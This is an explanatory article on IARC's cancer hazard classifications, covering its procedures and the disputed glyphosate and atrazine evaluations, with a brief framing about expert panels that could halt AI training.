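# IARC's cancer hazard classifications under attack, and what they suggest for expert findings that would halt AI training

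## What does IARC decide when it classifies a cancer hazard?

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is the cancer research agency of the World Health Organization (WHO). It is based in Lyon, France, and has its own member states, statute and budget. It is best known for concluding that processed meat causes cancer, that the weedkiller glyphosate probably does, and that radio waves from mobile phones possibly do.

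IARC publishes each classification in a Monograph, an evaluation of whether an agent can cause cancer in humans. An agent can be a chemical, a food, a virus, a kind of radiation, a habit or an occupation, such as working as a painter. For each volume, IARC convenes a new panel of outside scientists, called the Working Group, which decides only how strong the evidence is that the agent can cause cancer. The Working Group does not estimate how many people the agent will harm at the doses they actually encounter, or recommend bans, restrictions or labels.

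### Where the Monographs came from

In early 1963 Yves Poggioli, a journalist in Nice who had lost his wife to cancer, began to lobby for an international centre against the disease, funded from nuclear arms budgets. He won over Emmanuel d'Astier de La Vigerie, a newspaper editor and former Resistance leader who had access to President de Gaulle. That November d'Astier and 12 other French public figures published a letter asking France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to give up 0.5% of their military budgets. De Gaulle replied within two days, according to IARC's history of the founding, and WHO's member states passed the founding resolution in May 1965. IARC's membership page lists five founders (West Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States) and, in a copy from 2024, 27 member countries. The arms money never came, according to *International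 Agency for Research on Cancer*, Saracci and Wild's history of the agency's first fifty years. The agency has had to depend on money from its members and other funders.

IARC soon received requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. An advisory committee recommended an expert compendium in 1970, and IARC's Governing Council agreed to one the following year, according to the Preamble, the published rules for making Monographs (IARC, 2019). Lorenzo Tomatis, an Italian cancer pathologist who later directed the agency, founded the programme. The first volume came out in 1972 and covered subjects including chloroform, beryllium and the aflatoxins (poisons from mould). Other scientists had reviewed carcinogens before, but according to IARC's *Carcinogens in the Human Environment*, the programme was new in that every agent went through the same procedure and leading experts checked one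 another's reading of the studies in open discussion. The early Working Groups chose their own wording for their conclusions, and the graded classes in use today date from 1987–1988.

The title of the series has changed several times, but it contained the word "risk" or "risks" from 1971 until 2019, when IARC switched to "identification of carcinogenic hazards". The glyphosate verdict of 2015 therefore belonged to a series with "risks" on the cover, although IARC was already telling the public that it did not measure risk. IARC itself caused some of the confusion about what it does.

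### The four groups

IARC sorts agents into four groups. The totals below come from its online database at the end of October 2026. The third column follows a plain-language sheet that IARC issued in 2015. It leaves out other combinations that the full rules allow, some of which rest on evidence about how an agent acts on cells.

| Group | Wording | What usually lies behind it | Agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
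| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Convincing evidence from studies of people | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Some evidence in people, short of conclusive, and convincing evidence in laboratory animals | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | Convincing evidence in animals with little or none in people, or weaker evidence in both | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Too little evidence to judge | 498 |

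IARC picks agents that are already suspected of causing cancer, so it is not surprising that a little over half of these 1,060 are in Groups 1, 2A and 2B. Being in Group 3 does not clear an agent, since agents are usually put there because the studies are too few or too poor. The current scheme has no group for agents that are probably not carcinogenic. IARC used to have one, Group 4, but had placed only one agent in it by the agency's fiftieth anniversary in 2015. A manufacturer whose product is evaluated can therefore hope for "not classifiable" at best, so it has much more to lose than to gain.

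The words "probably" and "possibly" cause most of the misunderstanding. They describe how strong the evidence is that an agent raises the risk of cancer at all, but IARC complains in *Carcinogens in the Human Environment* that readers take them to mean that the agent raises it by a small amount. Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") means the evidence is stronger than for Group 2B ("possibly carcinogenic"), but the Preamble gives neither word a numerical value. A Working Group that chooses "probably" has therefore not decided that the chance that the agent causes cancer is above 50%.

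An agent's classification can also change, because it is based on the studies that existed when the meeting took place. IARC (2026) reported in its July newsletter that 24 agents had newly entered Group 1 since a review of the whole group in 2008–2009, and that the evidence had strengthened for several Group 2A agents now awaiting re-evaluation.

The totals in the table leave out one recent case. Europa Press' *La OMS considera que fumar cannabis es probablemente cancerígeno* (2026) reported IARC's announcement in December 2026 that a Working Group had put cannabis smoking in Group 2A, where glyphosate has been since 2015. The panel had limited evidence from studies of people, which concerned a kind of testicular tumour, and strong evidence that the smoke acts on the body in ways typical of carcinogens. Cannabis smoke and a weedkiller are very different exposures, but they share a group because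 two panels, eleven years apart, found the evidence that each causes cancer strong but incomplete. IARC added that cannabis rolled with tobacco belongs in Group 1, like any other smoked tobacco. The mixture is in the higher group because the evidence on tobacco is conclusive.

### Hazard and risk

The Preamble to the IARC Monographs defines a cancer hazard as an agent that can cause cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. The Monographs deal with hazards.

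Group 1 includes hazards that raise cancer risk by very different amounts, such as tobacco smoking and processed meat. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer about 20 times, according to *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, a page from The Nutrition Source at Harvard's school of public health, whereas every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily is associated with an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer. If a group of non-smokers had 100 lung cancers, the same number of smokers, alike in other respects, would have about 2,000. If a group of people had 100 colorectal cancers, adding 50 grams of processed meat to everyone's daily diet would raise the count to about 118.

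Tobacco also causes roughly thirty times as many cancer deaths as diets high in processed meat, about 1 million a year compared with about 34,000, according to WHO's *Cancer*, a page of questions and answers on meat. Those estimates are more than ten years old, and a death toll depends on how many people are exposed as well as on the strength of the effect, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A newer study by WHO and IARC, summarised in International Business Times Australia's *Almost Half of Preventable Cancers Worldwide*, attributes 15% of the 18.7 million new cancers of 2022 to tobacco, or about 2.8 million cases.

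IARC puts bacon in the same group as cigarettes because its Working Groups judged that, for both, studies of people had ruled out other explanations for the link to cancer with reasonable confidence. The other explanations are chance, bias in how researchers collected the data, and confounding, which is some other difference between people who were exposed to the agent and people who weren't. An agent that meets this standard goes into Group 1 however small its effect.

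Exposure varies just as widely within a group. In its 2015 sheet, IARC compares air pollution, which reaches everyone, with 1,2-dichloropropane, a chemical that few people encounter and that causes a rare bile duct cancer. Both are in Group 1. A more dangerous agent can even be in a lower group than a less dangerous one. A potent chemical that nobody has studied in people may be in Group 2B based on rat experiments, while a weak carcinogen with decades of good human data goes into Group 1. Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* also makes the point that Group 1 agents need not be more carcinogenic than those in Group 2B.

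IARC stops at hazard, although most people want to know the risk. It explains in the Preamble that a small risk may still matter if very many people are exposed, and that in many populations nobody knows how much of an agent people encounter. The 2015 sheet adds that new uses may bring much higher exposures. These are fair reasons to classify hazards as a first step. An agent's group is almost useless on its own to someone wondering whether to give up bacon, but more useful to a health ministry choosing which of thousands of chemicals to examine closely.

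### What a classification obliges anyone to do

When IARC classifies a cancer hazard, it makes no decision that binds a government, company or court. It also makes no recommendations on regulation or legislation, which its Preamble leaves to governments and other organisations. But IARC does say in the Preamble that identifying a cancer hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either at once or after a risk assessment. It does not specify what the action should be or who should take it.

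The insecticide DDT illustrates this division of labour. IARC's own laboratories had found liver tumours in mice given high doses of it. In 1991 the Monographs programme judged the evidence in animals sufficient but the evidence in people inconclusive, and classified DDT as "possibly carcinogenic". DDT also kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. In 2002 Tomatis and the colleagues who had run the mouse experiments still considered DDT a hazard, but concluded that limited, strictly controlled use should continue for public health, especially where no safe and affordable substitute existed. Weighing lives saved from malaria against possible cancers is a political and medical judgement, and Monographs do not include it.

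A classification can have large effects even without legal force. A regulator may open a review in response, a state law may impose duties based on IARC's list, a court may let a jury hear the classification as evidence, and customers may stop buying the product.

### Glyphosate

All of those routes were open in 2015, when a Working Group put glyphosate in Group 2A. Glyphosate kills plants by disrupting a biochemical pathway that plants and some microbes have but humans lack. Monsanto, an American agrochemical company, began selling it in 1974 as Roundup, a formulation (the product as sold) that contains glyphosate and other ingredients. Glyphosate weedkillers are now the most widely used in the world, according to FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026). Farm workers probably get the highest doses, but traces turn up in many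 foods, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention detected it in the urine of most people it tested. The body clears the chemical quickly. The dose that kills half of a group of rats is more than 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which makes glyphosate less acutely toxic than table salt. Acute toxicity doesn't measure cancer risk, however, which depends on the effects of exposure over years.

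A product that farmers and gardeners spray by hand sells partly on its reputation for safety, and a finding of "probably carcinogenic" put that reputation in doubt. Monsanto had more at stake than the weedkiller itself, because it also sold seed for crops it had engineered to survive the spray. Lawyers could also cite the finding, and thousands of people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, later sued over Roundup. Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, proposed in February 2026 to settle current and future cases for $7.25 billion. In the same week, President Trump signed an order to promote glyphosate production as a matter of national security. Bayer is the only company that makes glyphosate in the United States.

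Monsanto could also point to three official bodies that disagreed with IARC on glyphosate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which pesticides companies may sell in the United States, and on what terms. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives the European Union scientific advice on food and pesticide safety. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) classifies chemicals by hazard under EU law, so its task is closer to IARC's than EPA's is.

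David Eastmond, a toxicologist who sat on a separate WHO committee that looked at glyphosate residues in food in 2016, told FactCheck.org that the human, animal and mechanistic studies are all "messy" and that people interpret them differently. Competent scientists can disagree in good faith over such evidence, but a company with billions at stake can also find plenty in it to dispute. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these two kinds of disagreement apart.

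In 2006 Tomatis, the founder of the Monographs, wrote that "powerful economic interests" had interfered with the prevention of cancer from the very beginning, because companies saw any sign of a cancer risk as a threat to their profits. He was hardly a neutral witness, so his claim needs checking against what happened. When an expert finding threatens powerful parties, the experts may stand by it and see nobody act on it, or it may change what people buy and sell but harm the experts' own institution. The same could happen to a panel that ruled that an AI system had reached a capability at which an agreed rule required its developer to stop training. The dispute over glyphosate provides more than ten years of evidence on how such a fight goes.

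## How does a Working Group get from studies to a classification?

Much of the argument over glyphosate is about who sat on the panel, which studies the members read, and how they turned uneven evidence into a classification. IARC sets out its procedure in the Preamble, which it updated ten times between 1977 and 2019. The 2015 glyphosate panel worked under the 2006 version. Panels now work under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), including the one that evaluated the weedkiller atrazine in 2025. Atrazine is a useful example because, like glyphosate, it is one of the main weedkillers in the United States, where farmers spray it on crops such as corn and sorghum. The European Union has banned it.

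### Choosing the agent and the panel

About every five years, IARC convenes an advisory group that considers nominations from scientists, government agencies and the public and recommends agents for review. IARC then chooses among the recommended agents, and may add another out of turn if a new hazard looks urgent. In 1998 a panel put atrazine in Group 3 ("not classifiable"). According to IARC's Q&A on the new evaluation (2025), the 2024 advisory group gave atrazine high priority for a second look because there were new studies of people and animals and new evidence on how the chemical acts in the body.

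IARC announces its choices about a year ahead, which gives manufacturers plenty of warning. IARC's *Preliminary List of Agents* (2024) named atrazine on 23 September 2024, thirteen months before the meeting, along with the weedkiller alachlor and the fungicide vinclozolin. When IARC announces its choices, it also invites people to submit data, nominate experts and apply to attend as observers. The call for experts closes about eight months before the meeting and the call for data about one month before. IARC's *Volume 140* page gives 22 September 2025 as the deadline for data on atrazine.

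Before IARC invites anyone, the candidate fills in a WHO declaration of interests covering investments, jobs, consulting, paid testimony as an expert witness, research funding and public statements on the subject. IARC decides whether any of this amounts to a conflict. About two months before the meeting, it publishes the participants' names with a summary of their declared interests, partly so that outsiders can report omissions. IARC's *List of Participants* (2025) gives this information for the atrazine meeting. Companies and other third parties may not lobby the participants at any time.

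Only members of the Working Group may decide the classification, and IARC requires them to be free of conflicts of interest. If the panel needs the knowledge of someone who has a conflict, that person can take part as an invited specialist. Invited specialists may join the discussions and help describe how people are exposed to the agent, but they may not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. Work for plaintiffs can count as a conflict, as can work for industry. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) lists the epidemiologist Jack Siemiatycki as an invited specialist and notes that a plaintiff had retained him as an expert witness in a lawsuit over talcum powder.

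Observers and representatives of health agencies may attend, but they may speak only when the chair allows it. IARC scientists form the secretariat. They recruit the panel, search the literature, take notes and sometimes draft text, but during the evaluation they may only explain what the Preamble means.

*Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (Cattley, De Roos and colleagues, 2025), the atrazine panel's summary, lists four observers but no invited specialists or agency representatives. Syngenta, BASF and Bayer each employed one observer, and CropLife International, a pesticide trade association, paid the fourth's travel costs. IARC says it considers balance among observers, but there was none here. The companies could watch the panel work but had no say in the result.

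Financial declarations don't catch every kind of bias. The people who know most about a chemical have often published on it, so a panel may have to judge its own members' work. Cattley and colleagues cite a study of nasal tumours from alachlor by M.B. Genter and a study of vinclozolin by S. Lorenzetti, both of whom sat on the panel. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, an account of the 2019 revision by the people who worked on it, call this danger "careerism". They reply that decades of experience show the vast majority of members to be fair, but that assurance comes from people involved with IARC, and the safeguards are more reassuring. Someone unconnected with a study has to write or review its summary, and someone unconnected with it leads the discussion. Since 2019 IARC has also expected members to refrain from paid consulting or testimony on the agent until the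 full volume is out. The dispute over glyphosate involves similar questions about who had a conflict.

### Evidence that anyone can read

A Working Group normally considers only studies that have appeared in the open scientific literature or that a journal has accepted. It may also use final reports and databases that government agencies have made public, and doctoral theses, if they contain enough detail for members to judge the methods and results.

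The rule lets any outsider check the panel's reading of the evidence, and it prevents a company from handing over a flattering summary of a study that it keeps to itself. But it can exclude a lot of information when the agent is a pesticide. Manufacturers submit long-term animal studies to regulators to get their products approved, and some of these studies are never published in a journal. A regulator can read them in full, so the panel and the regulator may judge the same chemical on different evidence.

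IARC narrowed this gap in 2019 by giving regulators, and companies acting through them, an explicit opportunity to make unpublished studies public before the data deadline. The panel can use such a study only if it has enough information to judge the study's quality and results and to tell whether the findings were reported selectively.

The members of the atrazine panel used reviews of unpublished studies that EPA had posted on its website, most of them from the 1980s and 1990s. Some of the evidence against the manufacturers' products came from these reviews. Cattley and colleagues cite EPA's 1998 review of an unpublished two-year study for the finding that atrazine causes mammary tumours in rats. EPA reviews also supplied the tumour findings for vinclozolin in both mice and rats. The panel could consider industry's experiments under the public-data rule only because EPA had published its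 reviews, and the members still relied on EPA's account of the data.

### The meeting and the wait for the full volume

The members do much of the work before they meet. They read the studies found by the secretariat's searches, record why they exclude any, tabulate the designs and results, and note strengths and weaknesses. Other members of the same subgroup, usually two or more, then review each draft.

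The panel meets in Lyon for about eight days. It first splits into four subgroups, covering exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals, and mechanisms. The exposure subgroup helps judge how well each study measured people's exposure. The other three each propose a grade for the strength of their evidence. The whole panel then reviews the drafts and revises and adopts the grades. The chair proposes an overall classification, and the panel settles it. Nobody signs an individual section, because the whole volume counts as joint work.

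IARC asks for consensus, which it defines as broad agreement "but not necessarily unanimity". The chair may poll the members when a consensus isn't apparent. IARC doesn't say how many must agree, so it is unclear how narrow a majority could carry a classification. When members differ substantially, the volume may include the alternative views, with the reasons and degree of support for each, but it doesn't have to. Someone who reads only "Group 2A" cannot tell whether the panel was united.

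A short summary comes out two to four weeks after the meeting, usually in *The Lancet Oncology*. The atrazine summary took 17 days. IARC aims to publish the full volume about nine months after the meeting, but it expected the atrazine volume in late 2026 or early 2027, roughly a year or more after the panel met.

An EPA official seized on this delay, complaining that IARC was stirring up fear when the full assessment was so far off, according to The New Lede's *EPA dismisses new cancer warning on atrazine, echoing Syngenta criticisms* (2025). She added that EPA would consider any new science once the volume appeared. EPA had its own position to defend, since its earlier reviews had found no support for a link between atrazine and human cancer. Still, the complaint about timing is fair, because the classification makes news at once and critics have to wait many months for the detailed reasoning.

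### Grading the three streams of evidence

The Working Group separately grades what IARC calls the three "streams" of evidence: studies of cancer in humans, studies of cancer in animals, and evidence on mechanisms.

Evidence in humans is "sufficient" when studies show that cancer is more common with exposure and the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" when a causal explanation is credible but the panel cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or confounding. It is "inadequate" when the studies are missing, too poor, too imprecise or too inconsistent to support a conclusion. Another grade, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no association.

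The panel classed the evidence that alachlor causes cancer in humans as "limited". In one large study of American pesticide applicators, those with more exposure to alachlor had more cancer of the larynx, and the pattern held after the study adjusted for smoking, alcohol and other pesticides. The panel was satisfied that neither bias nor confounding explained it. But the panel could not rule out chance, even though the result was statistically significant, because this was a single study and nobody had a clear reason beforehand to expect cancer of the larynx.

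The grades for animal evidence depend more on counting. "Sufficient" evidence usually means an increase in malignant tumours, or in a suitable combination of benign and malignant ones, in any of these:

- two species
- two independent studies of one species
- both sexes of one species in a single well-conducted study

A single study in one sex of one species is enough only in exceptional cases, such as when tumours are of a very unusual type or appear at many sites. The evidence is "limited" if, for example, the agent produces only benign tumours.

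Mechanistic evidence concerns what an agent does inside cells and bodies. Panels now organise much of it around the "key characteristics of carcinogens", ten traits that Smith and colleagues described in 2016 after looking at agents already in Group 1. A carcinogen may have one or several of them:

1. It reacts readily with molecules such as DNA, or the body turns it into something that does.
2. It damages genetic material.
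3. It interferes with DNA repair or makes the genome unstable.
4. It changes how genes are switched on and off without altering their sequence.
5. It causes oxidative stress, a harmful excess of reactive oxygen compounds.
6. It causes chronic inflammation.
7. It suppresses the immune system.
8. It acts through receptors, such as those for hormones.
9. It makes cells able to divide without limit.
10. It alters how cells multiply, die or get nutrients.

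An obvious weakness of the list is that Smith and colleagues derived it from known carcinogens, which doesn't show how often harmless substances have the same traits. IARC acknowledges that non-carcinogens can also cause oxidative stress, and tells panels to be cautious about it unless other key characteristics accompany it.

The mechanistic grades are "strong", "limited" and "inadequate". A "strong" grade requires consistent results across several experimental systems. The panel must also specify whether the strong evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from experimental systems such as laboratory animals. An agent's group can depend on the source of the evidence.

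### From grades to a group

The table gives the 2019 rules for combining the grades. "Any" means the grade makes no difference, and "less than sufficient" covers all the lower grades.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanisms | Group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any, unless the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2A |
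| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with a member in Group 1 or 2A | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in experimental systems, or limited or inadequate | 2B |
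| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system | 2B |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 2B |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3 |
| All other combinations | | | 3 |

Group 2A generally needs support from two streams of evidence, at least one of which involves people or human cells, but one stream is enough for Group 2B. An agent can therefore be "probably carcinogenic" without any useful studies of cancer in people. This happened in March 2026 with tris(chloropropyl) phosphate, an industrial chemical produced in large volumes. According to IARC, the panel combined sufficient evidence in animals with strong mechanistic evidence in human cells. A panel may also depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why.

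Before 2019, panels first combined the human and animal grades into a provisional group, then considered whether the mechanistic evidence justified moving the agent up or down. Samet and colleagues trace the upgrades to 1982 and the criteria for moves in both directions to 1991. Panels now weigh all three streams together, as some had already begun to do before the revision. The new rules are stricter in one respect, because limited human evidence alone could once put an agent in Group 2A and now justifies only Group 2B. Classifications made under the old rules stand until a new panel re-evaluates the agent.

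The change makes little difference to glyphosate's classification. The 2015 panel found limited evidence in humans and sufficient evidence in animals, which leads to Group 2A under either version. Critics therefore can't attribute the classification to a method IARC has since abandoned, though they can still dispute how the panel graded the evidence.

### Atrazine in 2025

The atrazine panel judged that there was limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems. Under IARC's rules, limited human evidence puts an agent in Group 2A when combined with either sufficient animal evidence or strong mechanistic evidence, so atrazine qualified both ways.

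The animal evidence on atrazine came from several studies in which female rats of two strains developed malignant tumours. Atrazine also showed five of the ten key characteristics of carcinogens, including oxidative stress, inflammation and immune suppression.

The human evidence was much thinner. Studies of atrazine and non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole gave mixed results, and the panel called that evidence inadequate. The "limited" grade applies only to lymphomas with a genetic rearrangement called t(14;18), in which a piece of chromosome 14 has moved to chromosome 18. The rearrangement activates a gene that stops cells from dying when they should. Two studies had compared past exposures in people with this form of the disease and people without lymphoma. In one, researchers asked about triazines, the chemical family that includes atrazine, at a time when atrazine was the main triazine used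 in the area.

Cattley and colleagues report a combined odds ratio of 2.03 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 3.68). The odds of having been exposed were about twice as high among the patients, but the data are compatible with odds anywhere from 12% higher to nearly four times as high. Neither study found an increase for lymphomas without the rearrangement.

That contrast answers a standard objection to this kind of study, that people with cancer search their memories harder for possible causes. The patients did not know whether their tumours carried the rearrangement, so selective memory should have raised the figures for both forms. The panel also thought that exposure to other pesticides could not explain so large an increase. It did not rule out chance, because it had only two studies and the estimate was imprecise.

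Vinclozolin received the same grades as atrazine for animal and mechanistic evidence, but its human evidence was inadequate, so it went into Group 2B. Atrazine would have gone there too if the panel had found those two studies, from 2001 and 2006, less convincing. Whether one of the world's most widely used weedkillers was classified as "possibly" or "probably" carcinogenic therefore depended on one judgement about a subtype of lymphoma. The panel gave good reasons for that judgement, but another group of competent epidemiologists might well have disagreed.

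### What industry asked for in 2018

The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical manufacturers, wanted to limit this sort of discretion. When IARC set out to revise the Preamble in 2018, the council asked for formal systematic review, classifications that accounted for dose and route of exposure, and public comment on draft evaluations.

IARC took written comments from more than 30 people and institutions and invited speakers from industry, health agencies and universities to a webinar. Twenty-one advisers from nine countries met that November to settle their recommendations, and a representative of the association attended as an observer. In their report, the advisers noted a recent tendency to dismiss evidence when it threatened somebody's interests, and they urged IARC to make its conclusions "fully defensible in the face of questioning".

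Industry got much of what it wanted on systematic review, which follows set steps for finding, selecting and appraising studies so that others can retrace them. IARC now has panels document their search terms and their reasons for excluding studies. Panels also judge the quality of each study they include, with new attention to how well researchers measured exposure. But the advisers refused to impose a fixed checklist or scoring system. They argued that observational studies of people differ too much for a formula, and that the tools were still changing quickly. Scores would let an outsider see exactly why one study counted for more than another, but somebody would still have to judge how many points to deduct for each flaw.

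The request about dose and route concerned the basic purpose of the Monographs. A tumour in a rat that swallowed a huge dose every day may mean little for someone who eats traces of the chemical in food. Panels consider whether the doses and routes in an experiment were appropriate, and they may summarise how cancer rates change with exposure within the range researchers have studied. But IARC puts any extrapolation to lower doses, or from animals to people, outside their task. It kept that boundary in 2019. Writing dose into the classification would have moved IARC towards the risk assessments that regulators already do.

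IARC also kept its drafts private. It argues that working papers give an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of what the panel will conclude after a week of discussion. The advisers considered the internal checking more rigorous than the peer review of a typical journal article. More people probably do read the text, but all of them belong to the panel that wrote it or to a group that IARC chose. Outside comments might catch an error before the classification makes news, but they would also give companies with large scientific staffs a chance to overwhelm the panel with objections. IARC has been more open about its rules. According to IARC (2006), it posted a draft of the previous Preamble in 2005 and took comments from anyone for two months.

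Some commenters in 2018 found the line between Groups 2A and 2B unclear, and the advisers considered merging the two. They decided against it because it would confuse the meaning of past classifications and force national authorities that use the groups to rework their procedures. They also looked for a replacement for "probably carcinogenic". They kept the phrase because other agencies' terms came with different criteria and new terms might have been hard to translate into French.

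## What evidence did the Working Group have on glyphosate, and what has come since?

On 3–10 March 2015, 17 experts from 11 countries met in Lyon to evaluate glyphosate and four insecticides. They graded the evidence on glyphosate as "limited" in humans, "sufficient" in animals and "strong" on mechanisms. Guyton, Loomis and colleagues (2015) briefly summarized the conclusions ten days later in *Carcinogenicity of tetrachlorvinphos, parathion, malathion, diazinon, and glyphosate*. The full volume, IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), gives the reasoning.

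### Studies of people up to 2015

The human evidence came mainly from farmers and other people who use weedkillers at work, so it concerns formulations such as Roundup rather than glyphosate alone. Most of it came from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with a disease, and a comparable group without it, about past exposures. The table gives the main results for non-Hodgkin lymphoma (NHL), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

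| Study | People with NHL (glyphosate users among them) | Odds ratio, simpler analysis | Odds ratio, more cautious analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, 2001 | 517 (51) | 1.26 (0.87–1.80) | 1.20 (0.83–1.74) |
| Sweden, 2002 | 515 (8) | 3.04 (1.08–8.52) | 1.85 (0.55–6.20) |
| US Midwest, 2003 | 650 (36) | 2.1 (1.1–4.0) | 1.6 (0.9–2.8) |
| Sweden, 2008 | 910 (29) | 2.02 (1.10–3.71) | 1.51 (0.77–2.94) |
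| France, 2009 | 244 (12) | not given | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) |

Where there are two figures, the more cautious one is lower, and none of the more cautious figures rules out 1 on its own. Confounding is the most likely reason for the drop in the Swedish studies, because farmers who spray glyphosate usually spray other pesticides too, and the 2008 study also linked NHL to another weedkiller, MCPA. Both American figures were already adjusted for other pesticides, but the lower one came from a statistical method that pulls extreme results towards the average.

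The numbers of exposed patients were also very small. A European study of 2,348 people with lymphoma found an odds ratio of 3.1 for one large class of lymphomas, but this estimate was based on four exposed patients and two exposed controls, and its confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 17.1.

Heavier use did seem to go with more disease. In the Canadian study, men who used glyphosate on more than two days a year had an odds ratio of 2.12 (1.20 to 3.73), while those who used it less had 1.0. The same researchers found a similar difference for multiple myeloma, a cancer that specialists now count as a type of NHL. In the 2008 Swedish study, the odds ratio was 2.36 (1.04 to 5.37) for people who used glyphosate on more than ten days a year, though that figure wasn't adjusted for other pesticides. Glyphosate would produce this pattern if it caused NHL, but only 23 of the heavier Canadian users had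 NHL, and fewer than half of the people invited as controls in that study took part.

The panel also had a cohort study, in which researchers record exposures first and then track who falls ill. The Agricultural Health Study follows licensed pesticide applicators in Iowa and North Carolina. Its first glyphosate results, from 2005, gave a relative risk of 1.1 (0.7 to 1.9), based on 92 cases of NHL. Newer results existed in 2015 but were unpublished, so the panel did not use them.

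A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. One from 2014 put the relative risk at 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0). The panel redid the calculation with the more fully adjusted Swedish figures and got 1.3 (1.03 to 1.65). That is an increase of about 30%, but the low end of the interval is just above 1, which would mean no increase. The panel seems to have used the higher of the two American figures. With the lower one, the average would be about 1.27 and the interval would start almost exactly at 1.

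A Monsanto-funded meta-analysis published in 2016 also gave 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6). The two sides therefore agreed on the estimate but disagreed about whether such a small increase came from glyphosate or from flaws that the studies shared.

The grade of "limited" fits this evidence well. Several studies in different countries found associations in the same direction, which made a causal explanation credible. But the associations shrank after adjustment, people with cancer may remember their exposures differently from people without it, and the one cohort study showed no clear increase.

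### Tumours in mice and rats

The panel based its grade of "sufficient" on four feeding experiments with pure glyphosate. All the tumours in the table were in males. Doses are in parts per million (ppm) of the food in the first and third experiments, and in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day (mg/kg) in the others.

| Experiment and doses | Tumour | No glyphosate | Low | Middle | High |
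| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice: 1,000, 5,000 and 30,000 ppm | Kidney tubule, benign or malignant | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Mice: 100, 300 and 1,000 mg/kg | Haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of blood vessels | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Rats: 2,000, 8,000 and 20,000 ppm | Pancreatic islet cell, benign | 1 of 58 | 8 of 57 | 5 of 60 | 7 of 59 |
| Rats: about 3, 10 and 31 mg/kg | Pancreatic islet cell, benign | 0 of 50 | 5 of 49 | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

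These numbers are small, and whether they are statistically significant depends on the test. In a comparison of the highest-dose mice with the untreated mice, three kidney tumours against one could easily be chance, and even four blood-vessel cancers against none narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The panel used a trend test to check whether tumours became more common as the dose rose across all four groups. Both mouse results were significant on that test. For the kidney tumours, the probability of a trend at least that strong arising by chance was 0.034.

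The panel gave extra weight to the kidney tumours because they are rare. In one published collection of untreated male mice of this strain, only 1 of 725 had one. Comparisons with such historical controls are useful when a tumour is too rare for 50 untreated animals to give a reliable background rate. They can also be misleading, because tumour rates vary between laboratories and over time. In this experiment, one of the 49 untreated mice also had a kidney tumour.

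The rat results are harder to interpret. In both experiments the low-dose group had the most pancreatic tumours, and the tumours were benign. If glyphosate caused them, one would expect more at higher doses, unless the effect levels off at a very low dose. One of the experiments also showed upward trends in benign liver tumours in males and benign thyroid tumours in females.

The two mouse experiments met the standard for "sufficient" evidence because they were independent studies of one species. But they produced different kinds of tumour, so neither replicated the other's finding. A stricter panel could have required the same tumour in both experiments and rated the evidence "limited".

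The rule that evidence must be public also limited what the panel could consider. In another experiment, 6 of 51 female rats on the highest dose had malignant mammary tumours, compared with 2 of 51 untreated rats, but IARC notes that the panel could not evaluate this experiment because the review article describing it gave too few details. European regulators had five unpublished rodent studies that the panel lacked, two of which reported upward trends in kidney tumours in mice. More data might have either strengthened or weakened the case for calling the animal evidence "sufficient".

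### DNA damage and oxidative stress

The panel found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage genetic material and cause oxidative stress. IARC says the evidence of genetic damage was strong for both pure glyphosate and glyphosate formulations. Both damaged DNA and chromosomes in laboratory mammals and in human and animal cells. The evidence of oxidative stress came from experiments in rodents and in cells. Standard tests for mutations in bacteria were negative.

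Some of the evidence came from studying people in Colombia, where the government sprayed glyphosate from aircraft to destroy coca crops. Researchers took blood from residents before and after spraying, and in several regions they found more micronuclei afterwards. Micronuclei are stray fragments of chromosome that form when a cell divides badly. But the increases did not closely track the amount of spraying, and the researchers judged the risk to be low.

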